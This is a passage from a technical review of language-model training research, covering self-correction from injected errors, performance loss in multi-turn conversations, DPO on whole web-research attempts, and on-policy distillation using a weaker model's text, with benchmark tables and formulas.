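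In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to correct themselves when the training data contains the right errors. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into a fifth of the worked solutions, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss covered the recognition and the correction but not the error itself, so the models did not learn to make the errors.

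The models learned to catch inserted errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors and only 8% of those made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct one, it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

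The inserted errors in multiplication were realistic. For each of 100 natural errors per model, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same step, and these included the exact natural error at least 95% of the time. The inserted errors probably differed from natural ones in where they occurred. An inserted error can land on a step that the model would otherwise get right, whereas a natural error occurs where the model itself tends to give the wrong answer. This is a reason to doubt that a rejected output will fix a policy's mistake just because it contains the same kind of error.

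*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for SFT. Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. SFT on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced this gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without training. Common SFT datasets contain almost no corrections, which may be why the models rarely attempt them.

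The two results are compatible because Tsui's main tests used errors from other sources. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. SFT can apparently teach a model to act on errors it can recognise, but it can't recognise most of its own. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit. Researchers caused errors by interfering with Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, and SFT made the model attempt more corrections without making the attempts more successful.

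Training on corrections of the model's own errors can also fall short. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found errors in attempts by two Qwen3 models and used SFT to train the models on verified corrections that started from those errors. The models became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but not at recovering from errors when they wrote the continuation themselves. This was a small pilot with at most 25 test questions per model, and the original models already got 86% to 92% right, which left little room for improvement.

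### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the input for later ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured the effect by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over several messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

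Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% when models got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. They date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe today's models.

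Later work supports the idea that a model's early replies cause many of the failures in multi-turn conversations. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined failed conversations about problems the model could usually solve in one turn. GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced 70% to 90% of the failures to the model's previous replies rather than to a new error in the last one. *MARS-Bench* (2025) presented the same sports commentary in one turn or in 20, and most models did worse with 20, although top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) instead attributes the failures to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and argues that their underlying ability is intact.

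None of these comparisons shows that single-turn training causes the drop, because the finished models they compare differ in many other ways. Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly, with mixed results. Reinforcement learning on single attempts raised second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 59.4%, so much of the benefit carried over to the second attempt. But the second attempt was still less accurate than the first, and only training on both attempts reversed that.

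A model's single-turn ability can also be used to train it for conversations. Chen and colleagues reward a model's last reply according to the probability the original model assigns it when all the user's information is in one message. They report that this works better than standard fine-tuning and that training on mathematics also helps with code.

### Triplets made of whole attempts

A triplet can cover many steps if each output is a complete attempt at a task. *OffSeeker* does this for web research, where an attempt contains the model's reasoning, its searches, the results and a final answer. The tasks are long, averaging 11 tool calls in a sample the developers measured. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT on 33,000 attempts by other models, then with DPO on its own best and worst attempts. The table compares this model with WebExplorer-8B, which used online reinforcement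 learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO helped on all six benchmarks, and each model led on three. SFT on other models' attempts had already produced most of OffSeeker's performance, so a model can learn to do long tasks from a fixed dataset. This may be because a complete attempt can include a failed search followed by a better one, which a polished answer would leave out.

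Training OffSeeker required no paid searches, although collecting the attempts involved searching the web. In a trial of online reinforcement learning, its developers spent about $350 on searches in 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. But such triplets give each attempt a single label, so if a good series of searches ends in a wrong conclusion, DPO makes those searches less likely too.

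### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives separate feedback on each token. The student, which is the policy in training, writes an output. A stronger teacher model then calculates how probable each token would be, given the student's own text up to that point. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, write the signal for token $y_t$ as

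$$R_t = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, and both probabilities depend on the input and the student's text so far. If the signal is positive, the update makes the token more likely in that context, and if it is negative, less likely. Then the student writes new outputs and the process repeats.

If the student gives "86" a probability of 0.30 in its forecast and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −3.4, which pushes the student's probability down strongly. The words before the number get signals near zero if both models give them about the same probability, so a good opening isn't penalised for a bad ending. The push stops when the student's probability reaches 0.01, whereas DPO has no such stopping point for an individual token.

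This resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert that gives feedback on situations the student has reached. It relies on the teacher to judge text that already contains mistakes, which the teacher can do poorly. Qiu and Agarwal studied a version in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also gets a worked solution. This teacher reached a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time when it continued from the student's errors, but it flagged only 13% to 26% of faulty attempts when prompted to judge whether they were correct so far. Its token probabilities also didn't reliably separate correct attempts from faulty ones. A teacher can apparently recover from an error even when its scores don't show the student where the error was.

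### Learning from a weaker model's text

Hwang and colleagues add a counterpart to the rejected output. Some or all of the text comes from a model weaker than the student, which they call the negative policy, and the teacher scores it in the same way. On average, the signal for the weaker model's tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_n}[R_t] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

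where $\pi_n$ is the negative policy. This is negative whenever the weaker model is closer to the student than to the teacher, so training tends to move the student away from the weaker model. Good tokens in the weaker model's text can still become more likely, which a rejected output in DPO doesn't allow.

The method should help most when the two models make the same mistakes. If the student writes "86" in 30% of its forecasts and the weaker model does so in 50% of its own, the teacher has more chances to correct that mistake in the weaker model's text.

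For Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 35.7 before training, 48.3 after ordinary on-policy distillation and 56.3 after distillation with text from Qwen3-0.6B. With extended reasoning, using Qwen3-0.6B's text gave a much smaller gain over ordinary on-policy distillation, about 2 points across 13 tests. The runs with the weaker model's text used no other text, so they were entirely off-policy despite the method's name.

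The weaker model's text also worked better than deliberately worsened text from the student. The average score on four tests was 42.9 with the student's ordinary outputs, 43.9 when a prompt told the student to solve problems at an elementary-school level, and 46.3 with the weaker model's outputs. Text from models stronger than the student did worse than the student's own. This is good evidence that another model's bad outputs can be useful, at least when that model is from the same family as the student and a teacher scores every token. It doesn't show that the same text would work as well in triplets, where training pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected output.

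The methods also differ in what they need during training:

| Method | Feedback on a 1,000-token output | Work during training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A target for each token | The policy scores stored text |
| DPO | One label, shared with a second output | The policy and the reference model score two stored outputs |
| On-policy distillation | A score for each token | The student writes, and the teacher and student score the text |
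| The same, with only a weaker model's text | A score for each token | The teacher and student score stored text |

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, so a model that returns only text can't be the teacher. Generating outputs also takes up much of the training time. Using stored text from the weaker model cut training time for Qwen3-1.7B from 9 hours 19 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes on eight H100 processors, not counting the time to generate that text. Hwang and colleagues' main experiments compare versions of on-policy distillation with each other, so they don't show how much better it is than SFT or DPO for the same amount of computation.
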